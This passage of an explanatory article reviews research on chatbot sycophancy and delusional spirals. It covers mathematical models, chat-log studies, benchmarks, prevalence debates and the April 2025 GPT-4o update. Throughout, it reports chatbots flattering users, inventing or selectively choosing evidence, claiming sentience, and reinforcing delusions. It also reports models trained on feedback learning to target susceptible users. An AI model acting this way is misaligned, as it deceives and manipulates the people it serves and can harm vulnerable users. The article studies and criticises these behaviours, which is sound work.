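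### A chatbot that reports only true facts

One remedy is to stop chatbots from making things up. Many products now look up documents and cite them, which should make fabrication rarer. Chandra and colleagues modelled a factual chatbot, which is still sycophantic but must choose between the two true facts it has.

If the chatbot can't invent evidence, the model's rules put the catastrophic rate at no more than about 15%, even when the chatbot is sycophantic in every round. That is less than a third of the rate when it is free to invent. At π = 0.6, the user has to be about 85% sure of the false belief before the evidence starts to favour it, compared with 57% without the restriction. But the simulated rate still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.1. A chatbot can still mislead with true information, for example by describing someone's allergic reaction but leaving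 out a study of ten thousand people who were fine.

Batista and Griffiths tested a similar idea on 557 people. Each participant saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people start with a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied more sequences, and participants stated their guess and how sure they were of it.

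The chatbot showed one group sequences that fitted both the real rule and the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12. Although this information was accurate, only 8.4% of the group found the rule, and their confidence rose by 9.5 points out of 100. Among participants who saw even numbers picked without regard to their guess, 29.5% found the rule and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. When GPT-5.1 had no instructions about which sequences to choose, participants did about as badly as with the version told to confirm guesses. Only 5.9% found the rule, and confidence rose by 5.4 points.

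A version told to make people feel clever, with no instructions about sequences, did no worse, with a discovery rate of 11.8%, so the choice of examples may matter more than the praise. Sequences chosen to contradict the participant's guess reduced confidence but raised discovery only to 14.1%, an increase that could be due to chance. The experiment took about five minutes, and participants had no reason to care about the answer. It supports the idea that selectively presenting true information can make people overconfident, but it does not show that doing so causes delusions.

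In the mathematical part of their paper, Batista and Griffiths derive a result similar to the even split at π = 1. If a chatbot generates examples from each user's own hypothesis, the beliefs of a large group of users make no progress toward the truth on average, while each user grows more certain of whatever she guessed.

### A user who knows about sycophancy

The other remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues gave the user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, including that it may invent facts. She doesn't know how sycophantic her own chatbot is, so she starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In each round, she updates her estimate of π together with her belief about the vaccine.

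A warned user gives agreement less weight. Suppose she knew that π was 0.5. When she voices the false belief and the chatbot supports it, she allows for the chance that it would have done so anyway, so her odds on the false belief rise by a factor of 1.14 instead of the earlier 1.5. It would take 35 such replies in a row to move her from 50% to 99% confidence. If π were 0.8, it would take 104, more than the conversation allows. She still gives contradiction full weight, because a sycophantic reply would never contradict her. If she has π right, each round moves her towards the truth on average, however convinced she is, and she can move away from it only by chance.

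In the simulations, the warned user has to estimate π, and she still does far better than the unwarned user. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, notes that the chart of catastrophic rates for warned users goes up to 1.5%, while the chart for unwarned users goes up to 60%. Some of the warned users' remaining errors are unavoidable, since anyone who acts on 99% certainty should expect to be wrong about one time in a hundred.

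Warned users are most at risk from moderate sycophancy. Their rate of catastrophic spirals was significantly above the baseline when the level of sycophancy, π, was from 0.1 to 0.5, and declined from 0.6 upwards. A chatbot that contradicts the user now and then looks reliable, so she gives real weight to its agreement, even when it is flattery. If the chatbot agrees with everything, she soon notices, but then she learns nothing from it and her confidence stays near 50%.

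Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. A prosecutor who chooses which evidence to gather can make a judge convict more often, even if the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

Real people may benefit less from a warning than the simulated user in the model does. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both began to suspect their chatbots of flattery but carried on regardless. In studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people became more sceptical when they noticed sycophancy, but others thought it harmless or even welcome. In practice, warnings also give users less information than the model assumes. EU law has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI since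 August 2026, PPC Land notes, but the rule doesn't cover their tendency to agree.

Combining both remedies doesn't eliminate the problem. When a warned user talks to a factual chatbot, catastrophic spirals are still significantly more common than at baseline once π reaches 0.2. The factual chatbot also misleads warned users more often than the one that invents facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because the factual chatbot's sycophancy is harder to detect, and its agreement rate supports this explanation. When the user voices the false belief, a fully sycophantic chatbot that can invent facts agrees every time, while a factual one agrees 64% of the time, which is closer to an honest chatbot's 40%.

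The remaining risk is small for any one user. Chandra and colleagues respond by quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". The arithmetic is correct, but most users never spend 100 rounds on a single doubtful belief.

### What the model leaves out

Chandra and colleagues regard their user as an upper limit on how well people could resist. If a perfect reasoner can spiral, they argue, we shouldn't be surprised when ordinary people do. This argument counters the claim that spirals are due to stupidity, but it doesn't show that real people would spiral more often, because the unwarned user is very easily moved. A single headline takes her from 50% to 60%, whereas the people who debated a chatbot in Jiang and colleagues' experiment hardly changed their opinions. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational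 thinkers, researchers formally prove* also says that real users are likely to behave very differently and that nobody knows how often such spirals occur.

The model also reduces belief to one question with two answers. The woman with the missed lunch might decide that her team dislikes her, that they forgot, or that one colleague is the problem, and her suspicion can become more elaborate as the conversation goes on. The user in the model also has no feelings, such as comfort from agreement or dread of being wrong, so the model leaves out the motivated reasoning that Dohnány and colleagues consider important.

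The model may understate the risk. Its chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, and nothing it said earlier affects its next report, so self-consistency plays no part. Each fact it reports is also new. A real chatbot can make the same point in five different ways, and a tired person might count it five times when an ideal reasoner would count it once.

The model also assumes that the user can't leave or ask anybody else. Outside information would make a large difference. In the model, when a completely convinced user talks to a factual chatbot that is always sycophantic, 64 of every hundred facts it reports support the false belief and 36 oppose it, a net 28 in the wrong direction. A hundred facts from an honest outside source would split 60 to 40 in favour of the truth, a net 20. She would therefore need about 140 outside facts for every hundred from the chatbot just to stop her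 conviction from growing. If the chatbot could invent facts, she would need 500 for every hundred.

Later models add some of the missing parts. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti find that belief settles at an extreme once feedback passes a threshold, though strong outside evidence can still dislodge it. Their *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) adds a social network in which a few well-connected, well-informed people can bring the rest back. It also describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral.

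Ghosh and colleagues also suggest that any user could test a chatbot by raising the same question in several separate conversations, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in others. In Chandra and colleagues' model, an impartial chatbot would support the false belief 40% of the time whichever way the user leaned. A fully sycophantic one limited to true facts would support it 64% of the time when the user leaned toward it and 16% when the user leaned away. Because each fact is drawn at random, the user would have to repeat the question several times to tell the two chatbots apart, and someone already convinced may see no reason to ask.

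## What chat logs and tests show about escalating beliefs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them. In one case it summarises, a user talked with a chatbot about the drug DMT, mistaken psychiatric diagnoses, and supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics. The user then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions.

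A chat log preserves what both sides wrote, in order, so it is better evidence about real users than a simulation in which a program writes the user's messages. But a log can't show what the user would have come to believe without a chatbot.

### What the logs contain

Many of the 19 people came through a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them, and journalists referred some of the others. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a minority were extremely long.

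Moore, Anthis and colleagues read samples of the logs, drew up 28 categories of message, and had a Gemini model apply them to the whole collection. On a test sample, the model's labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. In more than a third of their messages, chatbots told users that the users or their ideas had grand significance. One chatbot compared a user's insight to intellectual property worth billions of dollars. Nine of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as theories about faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience.

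More than 70% of chatbot messages contained at least one marker of sycophancy. That figure includes some harmless messages, because one of the most common markers was summarising what the user had just said, which a good listener also does.

Conversations went on over 50% longer after the chatbot claimed sentience than after other messages, and more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send or prompt them.

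### Four pathways of influence

Mehta and colleagues used almost the same collection, 390,447 messages from 19 people, to estimate how much each side influenced the other. They separated four pathways:

- chatbot to user, which they call belief reinforcement
- user to chatbot, or mirroring
- the user's influence on their own later messages, or belief entrenchment
- the chatbot's influence on its own later messages, or self-consistency

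A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, using the three previous messages as context. A message counted if it appeared to express belief in something impossible or highly implausible, unless it was a joke, fiction or a figure of speech. The model labelled 15.3% of user messages and 28.6% of chatbot messages as endorsing a delusion. These labels are rough. Human raters disagreed with about a third of them for user messages and a quarter for chatbot messages, and the raters often disagreed with each other.

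In the statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and this effect fades with every turn. The model uses a coefficient for the effect's initial strength and a half-life for the number of turns it takes to halve. The effects of successive messages add up, so several delusional messages in a row can raise the odds far more than one would.

| Pathway | Coefficient | Half-life (turns) | Odds multiplied by, after one turn | Odds multiplied by, after three turns | Average influence |
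|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.39 |

The coefficients and average influence are in log-odds, where each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The two columns of odds, calculated from the coefficients and half-lives, show the effect of a single message.

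A user's delusional message has a very strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect loses more than half its strength in one turn and is almost gone after three. A chatbot's message affects the user less at first, but its effect fades more slowly. Over whole conversations, chatbots had somewhat more influence on users, on average, than users had on chatbots, partly because chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often. However, the uncertainty ranges for the two averages overlap.

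The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. They multiplied the odds by more than seven for about a quarter of chatbot messages, while users' own earlier messages had an effect that large for only 2.8% of user messages.

The estimates also imply that a typical chatbot would endorse a delusion in about 7% of its messages if nothing delusional had come before. After a long unbroken run of endorsements, the influence of its own earlier messages alone would raise that to around 80%. In the small model described earlier, greater self-consistency made it easier for a loop to escalate, and self-consistency appears to be high in these logs.

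This two-way model fitted the logs much better than a version without influence from chatbot to user. The statistic comparing the two versions was 2,988, and it would average about 3 if the chatbot had no influence on the user. With so many messages, though, even a weak influence would produce a large statistic, so the coefficients are a better measure of how strong the influence is.

### Objections to the log studies

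The sample consists of people whose conversations went badly wrong, so the estimates may be too high for other users. Mehta and colleagues accept this but, like Chandra and colleagues, reply that even a tiny share of users is a lot of people. That is a good reason to study the group, but this sample doesn't show how an ordinary conversation would develop.

As with any Granger test, the order of events doesn't prove cause either. The labelling model's input also included the preceding messages, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was.

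Another weakness of the self-consistency estimate is that the statistical model accounted for differences between people but apparently not for differences between one person's conversations. If someone spends one conversation on a theory of consciousness and the next on a tax return, the chatbot's messages will resemble one another within each conversation because the subject stays the same. The estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself could include some of that resemblance.

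Another objection is that people have long built new technology into their delusions. A well-known 1919 paper described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them, in some cases through invisible wires. Radio and television later became material for delusions without necessarily causing them. In a 2025 case report, Pierre and colleagues raised the possibility that the same is true of chatbots, and that users' beliefs would have developed in much the same way without them.

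Unlike a chatbot, a radio doesn't adapt to its listener, and the comparison of the two models counts against the idea that chatbots merely repeat what users already believe. A chatbot could also make a delusion worse without having started it. Odd beliefs are fairly common, and a delusion's clinical seriousness depends on how strongly someone holds it, how much time they spend on it and how much distress it causes. Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may increase the first two. They labeled messages only for whether they endorsed a delusion, so they couldn't test this directly.

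### Tests with simulated users

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the posts of real people on Reddit. One group of these people had posted at least 100 times in forums on subjects such as paranoia, hallucinations and depersonalisation. The other group wrote about subjects such as cooking and engineering. Each simulated user then talked to GPT-5 or one of two smaller models for 34 turns, and a classifier scored how closely the language resembled posts from the first set of forums.

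Scores rose steadily for the first group and stayed level or fell for the second. The increase was strongest where users doubted reality or reasoned compulsively. When the researchers told the chatbot the user's current score, the rise was much smaller, which suggests that the chatbot's replies were contributing to it. However, a small language model played each user from five posts and may have exaggerated the traits in them. The classifier also measures writing style, and someone can describe feeling unreal without believing anything false.

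Spiral-Bench, which the researcher Sam Paech released in 2025, tests how chatbots handle a trusting user. Another language model, Kimi K2, plays this "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, and GPT-5 grades the chatbot's replies for behaviour such as pushing back, flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* lists early safety scores of over 86 for GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 and 22.4 for a version of DeepSeek-R1, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour.

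When Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) adapted the test for *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, they found that a single score can be misleading. Most researchers access a model through its API, a connection for software, because they can automate the work. Kirgis and colleagues also had research assistants paste messages by hand into the ChatGPT website, where ordinary users talk to the model. They ran 56 conversations from 14 opening messages.

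GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. GPT-5 showed more on the website than through the API, but the difference was smaller. On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on, when a user in a delusional spiral would presumably need them more. In one conversation, the simulated user kept chatting while saying it was in an ambulance and then at a hospital, and GPT-5 replied encouragingly without pointing out anything odd.

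Published scores for a model can become outdated even when its name stays the same. In August 2025, GPT-5's API showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

### Tests with a fixed script

Simulated users react to the chatbot, so two chatbots soon end up in different conversations. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* by sending the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imaginary month, to 15 models. The messages came from a stressed, isolated man who slept badly and gradually moved from odd experiences to psychotic beliefs, some about the AI itself. Four psychology students rated every reply.

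Claude Haiku 4.5 described the situation in clinical terms on day 3, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did so by day 6. Six older or slower models, including GPT-4o, took until day 21 or later. Four others never did, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, although their replies became more emotionally supportive as the man got worse.

Sterna and colleagues consider Haiku's response premature because the man had described only mild experiences by then. Recognising a crisis also doesn't always lead to useful action. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently recognised one from day 21, but it offered to help the man itself and never advised him to stop or limit his chatbot use. The Claude 4.5 models gave that advice on 23 to 28 of the 30 days.

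A test with a fixed script can measure only the chatbot's side of a feedback loop, because the scripted user sends the same next message whatever the chatbot replies. Each model also went through the script only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

### How newer models score

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a delusion changes how chatbots respond to distress, using simulated pairs of conversations in which the same character was equally distressed but held a delusional belief in only one. In the delusional versions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the belief in under 5% of turns, while four models with publicly available weights did so in 41% to 61%. These models recognised distress about equally well in both versions, but were far less likely to direct the user towards help in the delusional version.

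In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the real chat logs of 18 people who had reported harm. They gave newer models the conversation up to each user message and had them write the next reply. The models therefore responded after another chatbot had already encouraged the user. The table shows how often replies contained delusional content, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming sentience, and how often they expressed a personal bond with the user.

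| Replies | Delusional content | Personal bond |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the logs | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

The original replies are a poor baseline because the researchers picked excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly. Any second attempt would probably look better, and GPT-4o did improve greatly on its second attempt, even though most of the original conversations had involved GPT-4o. Comparing GPT-4o's second attempt with GPT-5.4 is fairer, and still shows a large improvement.

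Progress has been uneven, though. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model can also do well on one measure and poorly on another. Qwen3.5-9B produced little delusional content but discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. These tests do not cover the models companies have released since.

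An extra 100 earlier messages in a conversation raised the share of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how delusional the earlier replies had been. With 350 extra messages, models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. A safety test that uses only short conversations will therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is for the people who use it most.

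### How common the problem is

The most widely cited figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 of 800 million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Echo Chamber of One* that nobody outside the company has validated the estimate, and that it doesn't separate delusions linked to AI from other psychosis. People with psychosis also use chatbots for ordinary reasons, so some would show signs of it in their messages even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's beliefs.

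Such a small percentage is also easily distorted by mistakes. A detection system that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would produce a figure of 0.05% from errors alone. Moore, Anthis and colleagues checked 133 messages that their tool had flagged as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. Detection can also miss people who write indirectly or keep their beliefs to themselves. A weekly figure can't show how many different people are affected over a year.

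Medical records avoid some of these problems. Moore, Anthis and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes by Olsen and colleagues, which found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. But notes mention chatbots only if the patient brings them up or the doctor asks. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists routinely ask patients about their use of technology. That would give better figures in time. For now, neither source shows how many people have become delusional, or more delusional, because of a chatbot.

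### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Newspapers usually call these cases "AI psychosis". Psychosis normally covers hallucinations and disordered thinking as well as delusions, but most people in the reported cases have only delusions, so Moore, Anthis and colleagues prefer "AI delusions". Au Yeung and colleagues use "AI-associated psychosis", which avoids implying that AI was the cause.

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) object to treating the condition as a new disorder, arguing that only the subject of the delusions is new. Schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease can each lead someone to believe that the neighbours are spying on them, and these conditions may need different treatment. Grouping patients because their delusions involve AI could hide differences that matter to a doctor. They also criticise a 2025 definition from Au Yeung and others that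 was broad enough to include worsening anxiety. Their own is limited to psychotic symptoms.

Au Yeung and colleagues see advantages in a recognised label, which could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, give researchers common criteria for counting cases, and put pressure on developers. They also think the way chatbots help build and elaborate a delusion may be new. But they warn that a formal diagnosis might be premature while most of the evidence consists of news stories and individual case reports, and they leave the question open.

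It is also unclear what counts as a delusion. Many of the delusions in the chat logs were beliefs that the chatbot was sentient. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults thought AI systems were already conscious. A belief that common is hard to call a delusion on its own, although the label fits better when someone believes they have personally awakened a chatbot.

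Nielsen and Osler propose the term "existential drift" for a change in which a person's outlook becomes more and more private, while they still feel in touch with a shared world because the chatbot seems to share it. This change may not involve delusion, so if Nielsen and Osler are right, a study that counts delusional messages would miss people in the early stages.

### What interrupts the process

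Since self-consistency was the strongest pathway in the logs, Mehta and colleagues argue that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one. GPT-5.4's results in *DelusionEval* are promising because most of its replies were free of delusional content even after another chatbot had encouraged the user. But a model may depart more readily from another model's words than from its own. *DelusionEval* also never fed the new replies back into the conversation, so it doesn't show whether a recovery would last or how the user would react.

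The fixed-script test offers some evidence about whether a model can change course after its own earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.1 did not describe the man's state in clinical terms until day 21, when it abruptly began to, and it mostly continued to do so. Claude Opus 3 switched back and forth and never settled on either approach.

Telling a chatbot to forget the earlier conversation doesn't work well. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly insist on a wrong answer to a factual question, such as whether toads are frogs, then tried different ways to undo the effect. Shnaidman tested seven small models on two sets of questions, for a total of 14 combinations. When the user admitted the mistake, or the model was instructed to ignore the earlier claims, the model fully returned to normal in at most three of the 14. Deleting the earlier conversation worked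 in all 14, and replacing it with a neutral summary worked in 11.

Reliable evidence also helped, raising accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9% even with the conversation left in place. But Shnaidman took this evidence from the answers to the test, and nobody has such a source for a question like whether a user has a cosmic mission. Larger models may also recover more easily than the ones in this experiment.

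Aquilina and colleagues found that chatbots were less likely to confirm a delusion when told to check for delusional beliefs and then work out how to respond. Telling them to assess the user's distress before replying didn't have this effect. However, the models that most needed help were also unreliable at spotting delusions. Clinicians try to acknowledge a patient's feelings without agreeing with the belief, and flat contradiction often fails. Mehta and colleagues modelled only the effect of endorsing a delusion, so the logs can't yet show what kind of disagreement works best.

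Developers have introduced several safeguards. Character.AI ended open-ended role play for users under 18. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT would point people to real-world help and send some conversations to human reviewers when there was a risk of physical harm. It also passes especially sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, but Kirgis and colleagues note that outsiders have no practical way to test this system at scale.

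If passing conversations to another model makes users safer, the benefit may come from other differences in how developers trained that model rather than from extra reasoning. In *DelusionEval*, setting GPT-5.4 to reason at length reduced delusional content by 2.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A Qwen model used its reasoning to justify going along with a user, on the grounds that it was alive within the story they were telling.

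Some Claude models can end a conversation, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so after the last message of the 30-day script. Anthropic added this ability to protect the model's welfare, but it also stops a spiral in that conversation. However, it could leave someone in distress with no reply.

A user can get a similar effect by starting a new chat, which removes the earlier messages from the chatbot's input. Some people in the logs worked hard to prevent that effect. One asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into successive new conversations, revising it along the way.

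## How user approval and stored memory change the chatbot

Starting a new chat clears the earlier messages but not the notes the software has stored about the user. If enough users give flattering replies a thumbs-up, the company may train a more flattering model within months.

Memory affects only the person it describes. Ratings affect everybody, because one person's thumbs-up helps to shape the model that strangers will use.

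### From a thumbs-up to a new model

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to skip his brother's birthday dinner because the restaurant was too far away. The chatbot could praise him for protecting his time or suggest that he call his brother. The feedback loop then has four steps.

1. The man, or a paid rater, picks the reply he likes better.
2. The company uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer.
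3. The company trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.
4. Users of the new version get more agreement. If they come to expect it, they mark down blunter replies, and the company trains the next reward model on those ratings.

Even a weak preference can have a large effect at step 3. Reward models often follow the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the gap between two replies' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If people pick the agreeable reply 55% of the time, its score is higher by ln(55/45), or 0.2. In theory, full training then multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the original model. With β at 0.1, a model that agreed in 30% of its replies before training would agree in 76% afterward. Halving the penalty would raise that to 96%. The numbers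 in this example are invented. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the general rule that agreement starts to rise if replies endorsing the user's belief score higher on average than other replies.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants and identified human preference data as a possible source. In 2024, Williams and colleagues found that models trained on user feedback learned to target the most susceptible users when those users' traits were visible to the model. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) summarises that result and reproduces a similar pattern. A company that tested such a model only on typical users might not notice this behaviour.

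In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large sets of people's choices between chatbot replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three. The margin was often largest where the user was right, so the raters were partly rewarding accuracy. A model trained on these choices could still learn to agree with users even when they are wrong.

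Companies also use AI models to score replies during training, and these models can introduce sycophancy even when no user feedback is involved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write scoring instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The researchers hadn't mentioned sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

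The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some to score well on each value and others to score well on its opposite. After ten training steps, the two groups' rates of inappropriate agreement differed by 0.3 points. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies and the second in 36.9%. However, the researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

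### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of this process in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

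The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its standard behaviour tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone than sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI gave more weight to the trial users than to the expert testers, a decision it later called wrong. Its trials relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These are poor at detecting sycophancy, because a model that has learned to win approval will score well on them even if it does so by flattery.

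OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the problem, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The episode shows that changes in training can quickly make a chatbot more sycophantic, but it is unclear how much of the shift came from the thumbs data, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. OpenAI also withdrew the update before users' reactions to it could much influence the next version, so the feedback loop barely had time to repeat. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored that weekend, which suggests that users' reactions can help correct a chatbot as well as make it worse.

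### Do people prefer a chatbot that takes their side?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is at fault in a quarrel. Readers had blamed the poster every time, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

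In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel they had had with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with those who got critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
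|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Three-quarters of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received endorsement.

People rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were more likely to want to use the same source again. In the live chats, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and often described it as objective or fair. Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less, but neither the label nor a more mechanical style significantly weakened the reply's influence on their judgement. Simple labels therefore seem unlikely to interrupt the feedback loop.

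These experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may have come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more certain. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do after one conversation, but did not check whether they later apologised or returned to the chatbot.

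Participants clearly preferred sycophancy, but the rating data show only weak preferences for it. Part of the explanation may be that people like agreement more when their own conduct is in question. In one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' datasets, paid workers rated replies as if they had written the requests themselves, and agreeable replies won by 3.4 points when the request contained a mistaken moral claim. In another, real users voted on answers to their own questions, and the margin was 23.4 points. The datasets differ in other ways too, but if this explanation is right, users' thumbs-up ratings will push a model towards sycophancy more than paid raters' judgements will.

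### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this tension in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks, which they call "disempowerment potential": the chatbot might distort the user's view of reality, or the user might hand over moral judgements or personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner.

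Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations for distorted reality, one in 2,100 for moral judgements and one in 6,000 for personal actions. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for these effects appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

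In one group of severe cases, users described technical glitches or coincidences at work, and Claude declared them proof of surveillance. Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude might distort reality, and outright invention was rare. Most of these conversations escalated, but when users handed over moral judgements or actions, the pattern was usually stable, with people returning for the next verdict or the next message to send.

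Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values by using Claude's words or following its moral judgements, often with signs of regret. But they stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users can give a thumbs-down when they regret sending a message the chatbot wrote, but they have no reason to report a false belief they still think is true.

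High ratings don't automatically produce a worse model. Researchers tested a reward model on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. The reward model therefore did not simply reproduce users' approval of such replies, but it did little to prevent them either.

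The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. However, the share kept rising for months, and the users who gave ratings also seemed more vulnerable over time. Another possible reason is that newer models make fewer plain mistakes. As complaints about those mistakes decline, other kinds of conversation make up more of the sample, even if they are no more common overall.

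The classifications are also uncertain. More than 95% were within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a conversation rated severe could easily have been moderate.

### What memory carries into the next conversation

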